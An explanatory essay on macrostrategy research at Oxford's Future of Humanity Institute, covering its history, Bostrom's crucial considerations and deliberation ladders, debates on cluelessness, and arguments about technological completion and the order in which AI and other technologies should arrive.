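# Macrostrategy Research at the Future of Humanity Institute after 2010

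## What macrostrategy is and how the institute came to it

Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. Researchers ask which dangers could end or cripple that future, in what order powerful technologies should arrive, when it is wiser to withhold true information, and how to tell whether a well-meant plan will help or harm in the long run. The field got its name and much of its vocabulary from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and it closed in 2024.

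Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the institute since its early years, gives two definitions of macrostrategy in his closing history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Bostrom defines it as the study of "how long-term outcomes for humanity may be connected to present ...". Sandberg's own definition is the investigation of "which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake for the future of humanity". A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that would overturn a plan's direction rather than merely adjust it. Bostrom's definition describes a subject, while Sandberg's is closer to a working method of searching for the few facts that could have this effect. Both assume that people can study such distant outcomes with some rigor and learn something that matters for a decision. Sandberg treats this as an assumption that the institute spent years trying to test.

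Sandberg writes that the word "macrostrategy" emerged only in the institute's later years. Bostrom gave a talk titled *Macrostrategy* at the Bank of England on 11 April 2016. Its abstract (Bostrom, 2016) describes the problems facing anyone who wants to maximize the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions. In the same year the institute rewrote the mission statement on its website around "crucial considerations". The label therefore fits the earlier papers only in hindsight, though on his website Bostrom traces the worry behind it to his teenage years. He compares people to ants, busily hauling needles about with little idea whether it does any good.

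### The working concepts

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 people, and otherwise saving nobody, has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this measure it beats a sure rescue of 50. The formula sets no limit on the stakes, so even a very small chance of a big enough outcome dominates the sum. Much of macrostrategy comes from taking this seriously, though it may be a mistake to do so without limit. Bostrom described the difficulty in 2009 under the name "Pascal's mugging", where expected value can favor choices that look irrational because they offer a tiny chance of a vast but finite benefit. Sandberg grants that the puzzle bears on whether it is rational to study exotic risks at all.

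The vast stake is usually the survival of humanity. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, for example, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers disasters that kill nobody, such as a permanent halt to development. The definition excludes a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, which Bostrom classed as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it. He judged risks by the best estimate of their probability at the time. Because there was some concern before the first atomic test that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he counted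 the test as an existential risk, although physicists now know that such a fire was impossible.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much such a disaster would forfeit. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. Suppose an advanced civilization could draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Then every century of delay in settling the region loses about 10³⁸ potential lives. Even with only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss exceeds ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay. Bostrom nonetheless concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would forfeit all of that time, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last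 years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so for someone who wants to maximize total welfare, cutting existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The exact numbers hardly matter to this argument, because even large errors would not close the gap between the two quantities. Two assumptions about value matter much more. Welfare must add up across people, at least in large part, and a good life in the far future must count for nearly as much as a good life now. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which people's main duties are to those who exist or will exist, and they owe nothing to people who merely might have existed. On that view, sudden extinction would cut perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion or so lives then under way. That is a terrible loss, but Bostrom put it in the same range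 as poverty and disease, so preventing it would not take priority over every other cause. If some people now alive might live long enough to share in the settled galaxy, they would also have a reason to want settlement sooner, which they would have to weigh against safety.

Readers have often taken the 2003 argument as a statement of Bostrom's own firm beliefs. He rejects this reading on his website, saying that many of his papers only explore what follows from a given set of assumptions and that he is no "consequentialist fanatic". The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum for effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), notes that writers now tend to use "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost by expanding late.

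The rule of thumb that goes with this reasoning is maxipok, which means maximizing the probability of an "OK" outcome, one without existential catastrophe. A planner using it doesn't have to rank all possible good futures, only compare the chances of avoiding catastrophe. However, the rule doesn't distinguish between a mediocre future and a magnificent one.

Two more terms describe where a civilization might end up. A civilization reaches technological maturity when it has acquired nearly every physically feasible capability. A singleton is a world with one top-level decision-maker, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant machine. A singleton could stop an arms race that rival states could not stop among themselves, but no outside power would remain to correct its mistakes.

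### The turn around 2010

Bostrom brought several of these ideas to Oxford, but the institute's first large project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, mainly drugs and other methods for improving cognition. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and its funding was limited. The technology writer James Martin gave the founding money, £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, through the Oxford school that then carried his name. According to Sandberg, members sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to bring in money and felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize as normal scholarship. They still held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008 and published a book on the subject that year.

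By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and the field's likely impact over the coming years looked small compared with that of catastrophic risk and artificial intelligence. The institute was applying its own doctrine about priorities to its own research. Chance also played a part. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI unexpectedly grew into a research project and then a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of the book circulated, and over 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety.

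The book became a bestseller, and large grants followed. In 2015 the institute's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The last grant was about ten times what Martin's school had provided up to 2012. Sandberg stresses that this money was not tied to a topic. Staff could start their own groups, and teams formed on biological risk and AI governance. The governance team left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg counts around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Bostrom puts the peak at about 50, perhaps because he includes some of the interns and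 visitors whom Sandberg counts separately.

Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The Faculty of Philosophy, the institute's home within the university, had limited capacity to hire for it, and in 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. The lead researchers and most of the younger ones gradually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom and Sandberg both blame university bureaucracy. They are not neutral witnesses, though Sandberg also says the institute neglected university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would be received.

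### The papers and the age of their ideas

The institute's main writings on macrostrategy appeared within about a decade. The dates below follow Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* and the list of key papers that the Future of Humanity Institute left on its website:

- 2009: *The Future of Humanity*, by Bostrom, on the broad paths that civilization might take.
- 2011: *Information Hazards*, by Bostrom, a classification of the harms that true information can do.
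- 2013: *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by Bostrom, a fuller statement of the case from 2002 and 2003.
- 2013: *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a model of competing AI projects that reached a journal in 2016.
- 2014: *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk by Bostrom.
- 2014: *Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, which also deals with the order in which technologies should arrive.
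- 2016: *The Unilateralist's Curse*, by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg, on well-meaning people who can each act alone.
- 2017: *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by Bostrom.
- 2019: *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Gregory Lewis and colleagues.
- 2019: *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by Bostrom, on technologies that would devastate civilization by default.

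Alongside these, members wrote shorter pieces on questions such as how to value work on a problem of unknown difficulty.

Several of the leading ideas are older than the turn to AI. Sandberg traces differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, published three years before the institute existed. Bostrom was using the term "crucial consideration" by 2006. The technological completion conjecture, a claim about which capabilities humanity will eventually obtain, dates from *The Future of Humanity* in 2009, and Bostrom had a first version of *Information Hazards* that same year. Part of the work in the decade after 2010 was therefore to develop earlier ideas. Co-authors turned some intuitions into models, and specialists applied others in fields such as biology. The unilateralist's curse, the race model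 and the vulnerable world hypothesis have the best claim to be new. Bostrom is an author of all three, so the institute's macrostrategy depended heavily on him even when its staff was largest.

### Successors

Bostrom is now principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded, and still works on his earlier questions. In early 2026, users of the forum LessWrong posted links to two new papers of his, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and *How Big Is the Cosmic Endowment?*, the second of which is about the quantity central to the 2003 argument.

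The institute's closest successor in style is Forethought, which the philosopher William MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started in mid-2024. In its launch announcement, Forethought named the Oxford institute as an inspiration and said it meant to stay small. In August 2026, its *Careers* page mentioned offices in Oxford and Berkeley and research on AI-enabled coups, the governance of resources in space and the speed of AI-driven progress. The group was still publishing in October 2026.

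Beyond these two, the field is small. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours lists around a dozen organizations in its guide *Macrostrategy research*, and several of them do this work only on the side. It estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions, has also shut down. The subject has also narrowed towards AI. 80,000 Hours thinks it is increasingly hard to do serious macrostrategy without considering AI to some extent, and MATS, a training programme for researchers, advertises "AI macrostrategy", meaning strategic questions about the transition to advanced AI.

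Forethought's founders also differ from maxipok, at least in emphasis. They wrote at the launch that most work on the long-term future so far had aimed at avoiding catastrophe, but that "achieving a near-best future might be even more important". If they are right, humanity could avoid every existential catastrophe on Bostrom's list and still end up with a small fraction of what it might have had.

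## Crucial considerations: the 2014 talk and arguments that reverse a plan

If Forethought's founders are right, their point is a crucial consideration for everyone who has spent years trying to prevent catastrophe. Bostrom explained the concept at length in a talk at an effective altruism conference at All Souls College, Oxford, on 9 July 2014. He described the talk as very much a work in progress.

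*Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) starts with a hiker in a forest who has a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. She adjusts her direction and works out how much water she can pour away without running out. Then she notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere. Her careful adjustments are now worthless because they all relied on the needle.

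Bostrom informally defines a crucial consideration as one that changes a plan's direction. He also gives a narrower definition for utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. With that standard of value fixed, they pursue some high-level subgoal, such as faster economic growth, and a crucial consideration is one that radically changes the expected value of achieving it. The informal definition is broader because it could also include an argument against utilitarianism itself.

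He also names "crucial consideration components", which are arguments or facts that do not reverse a plan on their own but have a substantial chance of playing a central part in a reversal. Whether insects can feel may be one. A government could not choose a farming policy from the answer alone, but insects are so numerous that, if they can feel, the policy's effects on them might outweigh all its effects on people.

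Suppose, as an invented example, that a foundation can fund research into ways to make vaccines faster. It thinks the research has a 10 percent chance of success and that success would save a million lives, so the expected value is 100,000 lives. If the chance were only 8 percent, the expected value would fall to 80,000 lives and the foundation would still fund the research. Now suppose the 10 percent estimate stands, but a biologist points out that the published methods would also help someone build a dangerous virus. She estimates that they would raise the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 50 million people by one percentage point. That is an expected loss of 500,000 lives, which brings the total to minus 400,000. The foundation should now refuse, even though the vaccine research is as promising as before. Then a colleague reports that another laboratory will publish the same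 methods within a year, so the foundation would be responsible for only a tenth of the added danger. The expected loss shrinks to 50,000 lives, the total becomes plus 50,000, and the foundation should fund the research after all.

Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder, meaning a series of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in opposite directions.

### The nanotechnology ladder

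Bostrom's first ladder is a partly humorous one about whether to vote. A citizen should vote to help elect the better candidate, but one vote almost never decides an election. The result affects millions of people, though, so even a tiny chance of deciding it may make voting worthwhile. But if the election is close enough for one vote to matter, about half the voters must be backing the wrong candidate, so either the candidates are about equally good or voters are poor judges. The citizen may think he is a better judge than most, but nearly everyone thinks that about themselves. The ladder has ten rungs, and Bostrom sees no reason to think it ends there.

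His serious example is public funding for nanotechnology, in the sense of building materials and machines molecule by molecule. Parts of it come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. In his slides Bostrom calls the subject "X-Tech", since the same pattern could apply to other technologies with large benefits and large dangers. Each rung adds a premise that changes the answer:

1. **Fund it.** Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
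2. **Don't fund it.** It could also give armies and terrorists new weapons of mass destruction. This danger is existential, so it outweighs the ordinary benefits.
3. **Fund it.** If the technology is possible, someone will almost certainly develop it sooner or later (the technological completion conjecture). When responsible people hold back, they leave it to irresponsible ones.
4. **Don't add funding.** The responsible developers are already ahead. More money would only get them there sooner, with less time to prepare for the dangers.
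5. **Push as hard as possible.** Almost nobody is preparing now, and people will start only when a massive project is under way. A project that starts early has less existing technology to build on and takes longer, so it gives people more years of serious preparation.
6. **Oppose extra funding.** The risk also depends on what else exists by then. Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could remove much of the danger from nanotechnology if either came first, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of those two.
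7. **Don't oppose it.** Opponents would make enemies of nanotechnology researchers and look anti-science to others. A small group can hardly change a national budget, but it might persuade researchers it is friendly with to add safeguards.

On both the fourth and fifth rungs, time to prepare is valuable, but one counts it from today and the other from the start of a big project. Which starting point is right is a factual question, and historians could help answer it by looking at when people began preparing for the dangers of earlier technologies. Whether the last rung applies depends on how much influence the reader has over budgets. Bostrom was speaking for a small group with little influence over them, but a national funding agency sets budgets and could reasonably stop at the sixth rung.

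Bostrom also gives no numbers for the ladder. In the vaccine example, the foundation could see that 500,000 is more than 100,000, but he never shows that each new premise on the ladder outweighs everything before it. An early start might lengthen the preparation by only a few months, for instance. Some of the rungs may therefore be ordinary considerations that look crucial because he states them one at a time.

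### Why utilitarian plans reverse more often

Few people go through this when they plan their own lives. Bostrom suggests four reasons why utilitarians should expect it more. The most convincing is that utilitarians get less feedback. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career, and they have learned from the results. Evolution has probably also shaped human wants to fit what people can get. A utilitarian cares about billions of years and about advanced civilizations that nobody has seen, so nobody has experience with most of what matters to her.

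The goal itself is also hard to understand. If the universe might be infinite, for example, it is unclear how to compare infinite amounts of well-being, or how anyone could add to them. Bostrom also thinks humanity may be fairly close to a turning point in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence. People can begin to see what will shape the future but cannot yet tell what to do about it. These problems matter less to someone with ordinary preferences, who probably doesn't think raising a thousand children is a thousand times better than raising one. Finally, researchers found some of the concepts they use to explore these questions only recently, so they are still making basic discoveries with them.

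If new concepts cause the reversals, they should become rarer as researchers use the concepts up. But if the cause is missing feedback, there is no reason to expect this, because nobody will see how a plan turned out a million years later.

Bostrom's example of how far this can go is a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that people no longer have to type every address by hand. The list takes almost no effort to set up and saves everyone time. However, its main effect on the world might be to bring advanced AI slightly closer, and if faster AI progress is dangerous, the secretary has probably made the world worse in expectation.

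### Chess programs and signposts

Nobody can trace every consequence of a mailing list, and chess players face a smaller version of the same problem. An ideal player would follow every possible line to the end of the game, but the number of positions grows exponentially. A chess program instead calculates perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then scores each resulting position with a simple formula, called an evaluation function:

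score = c₁ × material + c₂ × mobility + c₃ × king safety + c₄ × center control

The weights c₁ to c₄ come from the experience of chess masters or from machine learning. These features tend to go with winning, though none of them is the same as winning. Economists do something similar when they judge policies by a mix of output, employment, equality and the environment.

Bostrom wanted utilitarians to have a formula like the one chess players use to score a position by the weights of its pieces. He proposed maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a first approximation. Maxipok is still too abstract to score a particular grant, so he approximated it with wisdom, international coordination and developing technologies in the right order. The weights for these are harder to justify than the weights in chess, because chess masters have learned that a queen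 is worth more than a pawn by playing thousands of games to the end, and nobody has that experience with the survival of civilizations.

Bostrom calls a useful feature of this kind a signpost. People should have strong reason to know whether they want more or less of it, and they should be able to tell easily whether a given action increases it. Expected value is a poor signpost because, although more is better by definition, nobody can tell from a proposal how much it would add. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to count, but nobody knows whether the world is better with more of them there. Bostrom offered a dozen tentative guesses about better candidates, and for economic growth he could not say whether more or less was better.

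### Partial remedies

Bostrom had no crisp answer to the problem, but he listed several things to try. People who suspect that they are missing a crucial consideration should avoid hasty acts, especially irrevocable ones, and do more analysis. Suppose the vaccine foundation thinks a careful review is equally likely to find that the research would cause a net loss of 400,000 lives or a net gain of 50,000. Without a review, it should decline to fund the research and gain nothing, because funding it would lose 175,000 lives on average. With a review, it can fund the research only if the finding is favorable, which gains 25,000 lives on average. Expecting a reversal is therefore a reason to wait and investigate when waiting has few downsides.

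He also advises people to shrink their updates. When a new argument seems to change a plan's value enormously, someone who has seen many such arguments come and go should move only part of the way towards its conclusion. Bostrom's slides list the chess term "quiescence search" beside this advice. A chess program using this technique calculates past its usual depth during a run of captures, because the score halfway through an exchange is misleading. Shrinking an update may not change the decision, though. If the foundation moved only halfway towards the biologist's conclusion, its estimate would still be minus 150,000, and it would have to discount her argument by more than four-fifths before the research looked worth funding again. The advice does more to restrain people from acting drastically on a new argument than to help them decide which side to take.

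Bostrom suggests using a moral parliament to handle doubts about morality itself. Someone who gives utilitarianism a 60 percent chance of being true, and a theory based on individual rights 40 percent, imagines a parliament with 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 rights delegates. The delegates bargain, and she does what they agree on. Each side can give way on what it cares about least, so the utilitarians might win on the foundation's budget while the rights delegates secure a ban on deceiving donors. Bostrom thinks the model is unlikely to recommend anything completely crazy. It helps less with the nanotechnology ladder, where people who agree entirely about morality can still disagree about when preparation begins.

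Bostrom makes a related suggestion to give more weight to near-term and convenient objectives. Someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic, and whose altruistic reasoning is stuck on a ladder, should perhaps act more on selfish aims until that reasoning settles. His last remedy is to build civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, with less emphasis on gaining power than on becoming more inclined to use it well.

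### Why act on the current rung?

Immediately after the voting example, Bostrom asked how much reason people have to trust their current conclusion if they stopped looking for further considerations only because they ran out of energy. A long history of reversals seems to be evidence that the current conclusion will be overturned too.

An obvious answer is that unknown considerations are as likely to favor a plan as to count against it, so they cancel out. Philosophers have debated a very similar claim since James Lenman published *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* in 2000. As Chappell (2023) reconstructs the argument in *The Cluelessness Objection*, Lenman holds that nobody has any idea what the long-term effects of an action will be, yet under consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, those effects determine what people ought to do. Since an adequate moral theory must be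 able to guide action, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is inadequate. Chappell gives the example of a doctor who, centuries ago, saved a pregnant woman who was an ancestor of Hitler.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, agrees that actual effects don't cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some couple conceives and therefore which child they have. Everything that child does is then a consequence of helping her. If such effects are independent and equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their sum grows in proportion to the square root of their number. With 10,000 effects of equal size, the total is typically about 100 times the size of one.

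Expected value is different, because it depends on what the helper has reason to believe. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If the helper gives the two stories equal probability, they cancel out and don't affect her choice. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no evidence favoring one over another. The general rule leads to contradictions. For example, someone who knows nothing about the books on a shelf could give drawing a red one a probability of one half (red or not red) or one in ten (ten colors). Greaves replies that a restricted version must be right, since people rely on something like it for coin tosses and medical trials. However, *The Cluelessness Objection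 Revisited* argues that her division between easy and hard cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

She calls the hard cases complex cluelessness. In these cases, people have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects will be systematically better, some reasons to think the other's will be, and no clear way to weigh them. Mosquito nets, for example, save children from malaria but also change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so people can't simply treat them as equally strong. Deliberation ladders have the same structure. For example, the claim that preparation starts only with a big project is not symmetrical with the claim that more money leaves less time.

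Greaves models this with imprecise probabilities. Suppose the vaccine foundation can say only that its research would raise the chance of a pandemic by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The net value then ranges from plus 50,000 lives to minus 400,000, and the evidence gives no reason to settle on any point in between. One rule for such cases permits both funding and refusing, while a stricter rule permits neither. Greaves thinks the most promising account is that it is indeterminate which option is permissible, since this best explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable. She is tentative about all of it, because people face the same structure when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and most of them manage to decide. This suggests either that the worry about altruism is excessive or that her model misses its real source.

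Chappell is more optimistic. He argues that unknown effects cannot guide anyone, so the visible reasons stand until a skeptic shows how to revise them. On his view, saving a child still has the value of one life saved, however large the unknown stakes. I think this argument works better for mosquito nets than for nanotechnology, where the danger of new weapons is as visible as the hope of new medicines.

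Anthony DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, has since sharpened the objection. He starts from "unawareness", the fact that many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone in any detail. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) concludes that people who care equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times, cannot compare their options. *Cluelessness* (2026) breaks the case into three premises. First, to prefer one action on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. Second, if their picture of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason. Third, their picture is that coarse, partly because effective altruists have so often discovered considerations that reversed a plan. DiGiovanni adds that honesty and compassion can still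 guide people.

DiGiovanni also rejects the reply that unknown considerations cancel out, arguing that each new discovery should change what people expect of those still undiscovered, so the balance cannot last. This doesn't quite refute the reply, because a fan can rate a match as even while knowing that the first goal will change her mind. The argument does count against someone who declares the unknowns perfectly balanced again after every discovery.

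DiGiovanni's critics point out that people are also unaware of many things in ordinary decisions, yet are not clueless there. He answers that options become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that judgments about the whole future clearly depend on such choices. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, an essay on the EA Forum, accepts that unawareness is a serious problem but argues that people should begin with the reasons for and against particular actions. On this view, DiGiovanni's standard of total expected welfare makes a hard task harder. Much therefore depends on his first premise, which he says he feels relatively confused about.

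*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who are clueless about some effects of their actions set those effects aside and decide on the rest. For example, suppose a donation to a malaria charity is worth 10 units to one child, and a donation to a charity that grants wishes is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30 percent with the wish donation, but anywhere from 30 to 80 percent with the malaria donation. The wish donation therefore has an expected value of 6, and the malaria donation has one between minus 60 and 15. Bracketing sets aside the effects on future generations and so favors the malaria donation, which is worth 10 units rather than 1.

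The simplest version, which drops every individual whose outcome is unclear, can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Bob or Carl, while option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to the other man. Nobody has any idea which man each option would benefit. B produces more in total whatever happens, but if the donor drops both Bob and Carl, only Ann counts and A wins. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so B wins.

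Their method, bracketing, can still produce circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They offer a rule for sequences of choices that stops anyone from exploiting this, but they admit that the rule may not always recommend gathering information when it should. That is awkward for people who expect more crucial considerations, since Bostrom advised looking for them. Bracketing also generally favors near-term causes. A planner who applied it to nanotechnology could end up back on the first rung, if the medical benefits are clear and the effects on later generations are not.

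Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, limits the influence of uncertain arguments without discarding them. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, people combine their best guesses in a single chain of reasoning and accept its conclusion. In cluster thinking, they consider the choice from several perspectives, including expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and cap the weight of any perspective they are unsure of. With this cap, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another counts for no more than one that it is ten times better.

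Karnofsky compares a vaccination charity with one that does research towards space colonization. A sequence thinker cuts her estimate of the space charity's value by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent to allow for various doubts. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but she can still favor the space charity if she values colonization highly enough. A cluster thinker won't let one uncertain estimate decide his choice. He can climb a deliberation ladder without changing his plans at every rung, because he gives each new argument only limited weight.

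This approach will make Karnofsky slow to act on a strange argument that happens to be right. He admits that he at first resisted several ideas he later thought extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks. He recommends sequence thinking for finding ideas and cluster thinking for the final choice. He also expects most of the impact of a donation to come from factors nobody has thought of, and believes that common-sense morality and expert opinion often predict the direction of their effect. DiGiovanni objects that someone must explain why such rules of thumb would track consequences across the whole future, when their record comes from much more familiar situations.

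Another answer is to look for actions that are good at every known step. None of the seven steps about nanotechnology counts against preparing for its dangers, and several assume that preparation is valuable. A donor could pay for preparation without settling whether governments should fund the technology. But this approach is only safe to the extent that the list of steps is complete. Kollin and colleagues cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who notes that research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, may help people make biological weapons, and that warnings about catastrophic risks may give bad actors ideas.

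One advantage of capacity building over other plans that look robust is that people who deliberate better are more likely to notice when a plan is wrong, including this one. DiGiovanni treats a similar option, saving resources until the situation is clearer, as a possible exception to his argument, provided its supporters can justify it without arbitrary guesses. Bostrom thought capacity building looked robustly desirable but conceded that a further crucial consideration could overturn it too. Better knowledge and planning would also help people with destructive aims, so the value of capacity building depends heavily on whether people become more inclined to use power well as they gain more of it.

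## Technological completion and the order in which technologies should arrive

Bostrom separately defended the assumptions behind two rungs of his nanotechnology ladder. The assumption behind the third rung is that somebody will develop any possible technology sooner or later, and the one behind the sixth is that it matters a great deal which technology comes first.

### The completion conjecture

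In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom used the name "technological completion conjecture" for the claim that, unless people "effectively cease" to develop science and technology, they will eventually acquire every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He repeated the conjecture in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

The claim is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, and doesn't specify which machines will provide them. It covers only capabilities that are both important and basic. The version in the EA Forum's wiki, *Technological completion conjecture*, omits those two conditions, so it covers everything physics allows, which is harder to believe.

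Bostrom reasons that research fields help each other. If every government stopped funding one line of work, scientists in other fields would still improve computers, instruments and laboratory methods, until someone found an indirect route to the same capability or the neglected route became so easy that a tiny effort was enough. On this view, funding decisions can delay or hasten a capability but don't prevent it.

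Because of the words "effectively cease", the conjecture does not cover a future in which humanity dies out or stagnates forever. It does cover a ban on one technology, because other research would continue. If such a ban held forever while the rest of science flourished, the conjecture would be false, and Bostrom accepts that this could happen. He also accepts that some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach. In practice the conjecture is almost impossible to refute, because it sets no deadline for reaching a capability.

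If the conjecture is true, nobody can keep a dangerous capability out of the world forever without ending technological development. People can still influence when it arrives, what other technologies exist by then, and which laws and institutions are in place. They can also choose not to use it. Many countries could make chemical weapons, for example, but very few do.

Planning the order in which technologies should arrive requires some idea of which ones are coming. For this, Bostrom relies on what Drexler calls theoretical applied science, the use of simulations and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. It can show that a machine would work, but gives little indication of when anyone will build it.

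### Differential technological development

The resulting policy is differential technological development. Under the 2014 version, which the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* reproduces, people should slow down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones.

Suppose that a cheap method for making new viruses will arrive in 2040 and a vaccine against nearly all viruses in 2045, leaving the world exposed for five years. If funders bring the vaccine forward by three years and regulators delay the method by two, both will arrive in 2042. This policy is compatible with the completion conjecture because both technologies are still developed.

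Bostrom restated the case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that even if every possible technology is bound to come, protection should ideally arrive before the danger, and where it can't, people should try to shorten the gap. Delay also helps if civilization is slowly getting better at handling dangerous inventions. The paper compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and Bostrom admitted that the policy makes no sense if the color of each ball is a complete surprise, so people need clues about a technology before they have it. They also have to allow for links between technologies, which he pictured as elastic bands that pull other balls out along with the one drawn.

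### State risks, step risks and the preferred order

*Superintelligence* also divides dangers into two types. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition. The longer humanity lives on one planet without defenses against asteroids, the more likely a large one is to hit, and the longer rival states keep nuclear weapons, the more likely a nuclear war becomes. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is over. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thought the arrival of superintelligence was mainly a step risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague at the institute, later used the term "transition risk" for the same thing.

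This reasoning is behind the sixth rung of the ladder, where Bostrom preferred superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. People face only the AI risk if a safe AI comes first, but they face both the AI and nanotechnology risks if nanotechnology comes first.

With invented numbers, suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5 percent risk, and that a safe AI removes the nanotechnology risk completely. With AI first, the total risk is 10 percent. With nanotechnology first, humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving the first step and a 90 percent chance of surviving the second:

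1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145, or 14.5 percent

Bostrom pointed out that this argument could favor hurrying AI even if AI were the most dangerous technology. He also recognized that it assumes AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If researchers used the extra years to learn how to control AI, and its risk fell from 10 percent to 4, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 8.8 percent. The total risk is the same in either order if the later AI's risk is about 5.3 percent.

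Developing AI first may also require haste. If haste raised the risk from AI to 15 percent, that risk alone would exceed the 14.5 percent total for the slower order. A safe AI also might not remove the danger from nanotechnology. If it left that danger unchanged, the order would not matter. If it made nanotechnological weapons easier to build and raised their risk to 8 percent, the total risk with AI first would be 17.2 percent.

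State risks complicate the choice because waiting is also dangerous. Suppose a 20-year delay would cut the AI risk from 10 percent to 6. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk with the delay is about 8 percent, so waiting is better. If they carry 0.5 percent a year, the total is about 15 percent, and going ahead at once is better. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derived a rule for when to stop waiting. Humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe transition proportionally more than that year's other dangers lower the chance of surviving to attempt it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, which worried him.

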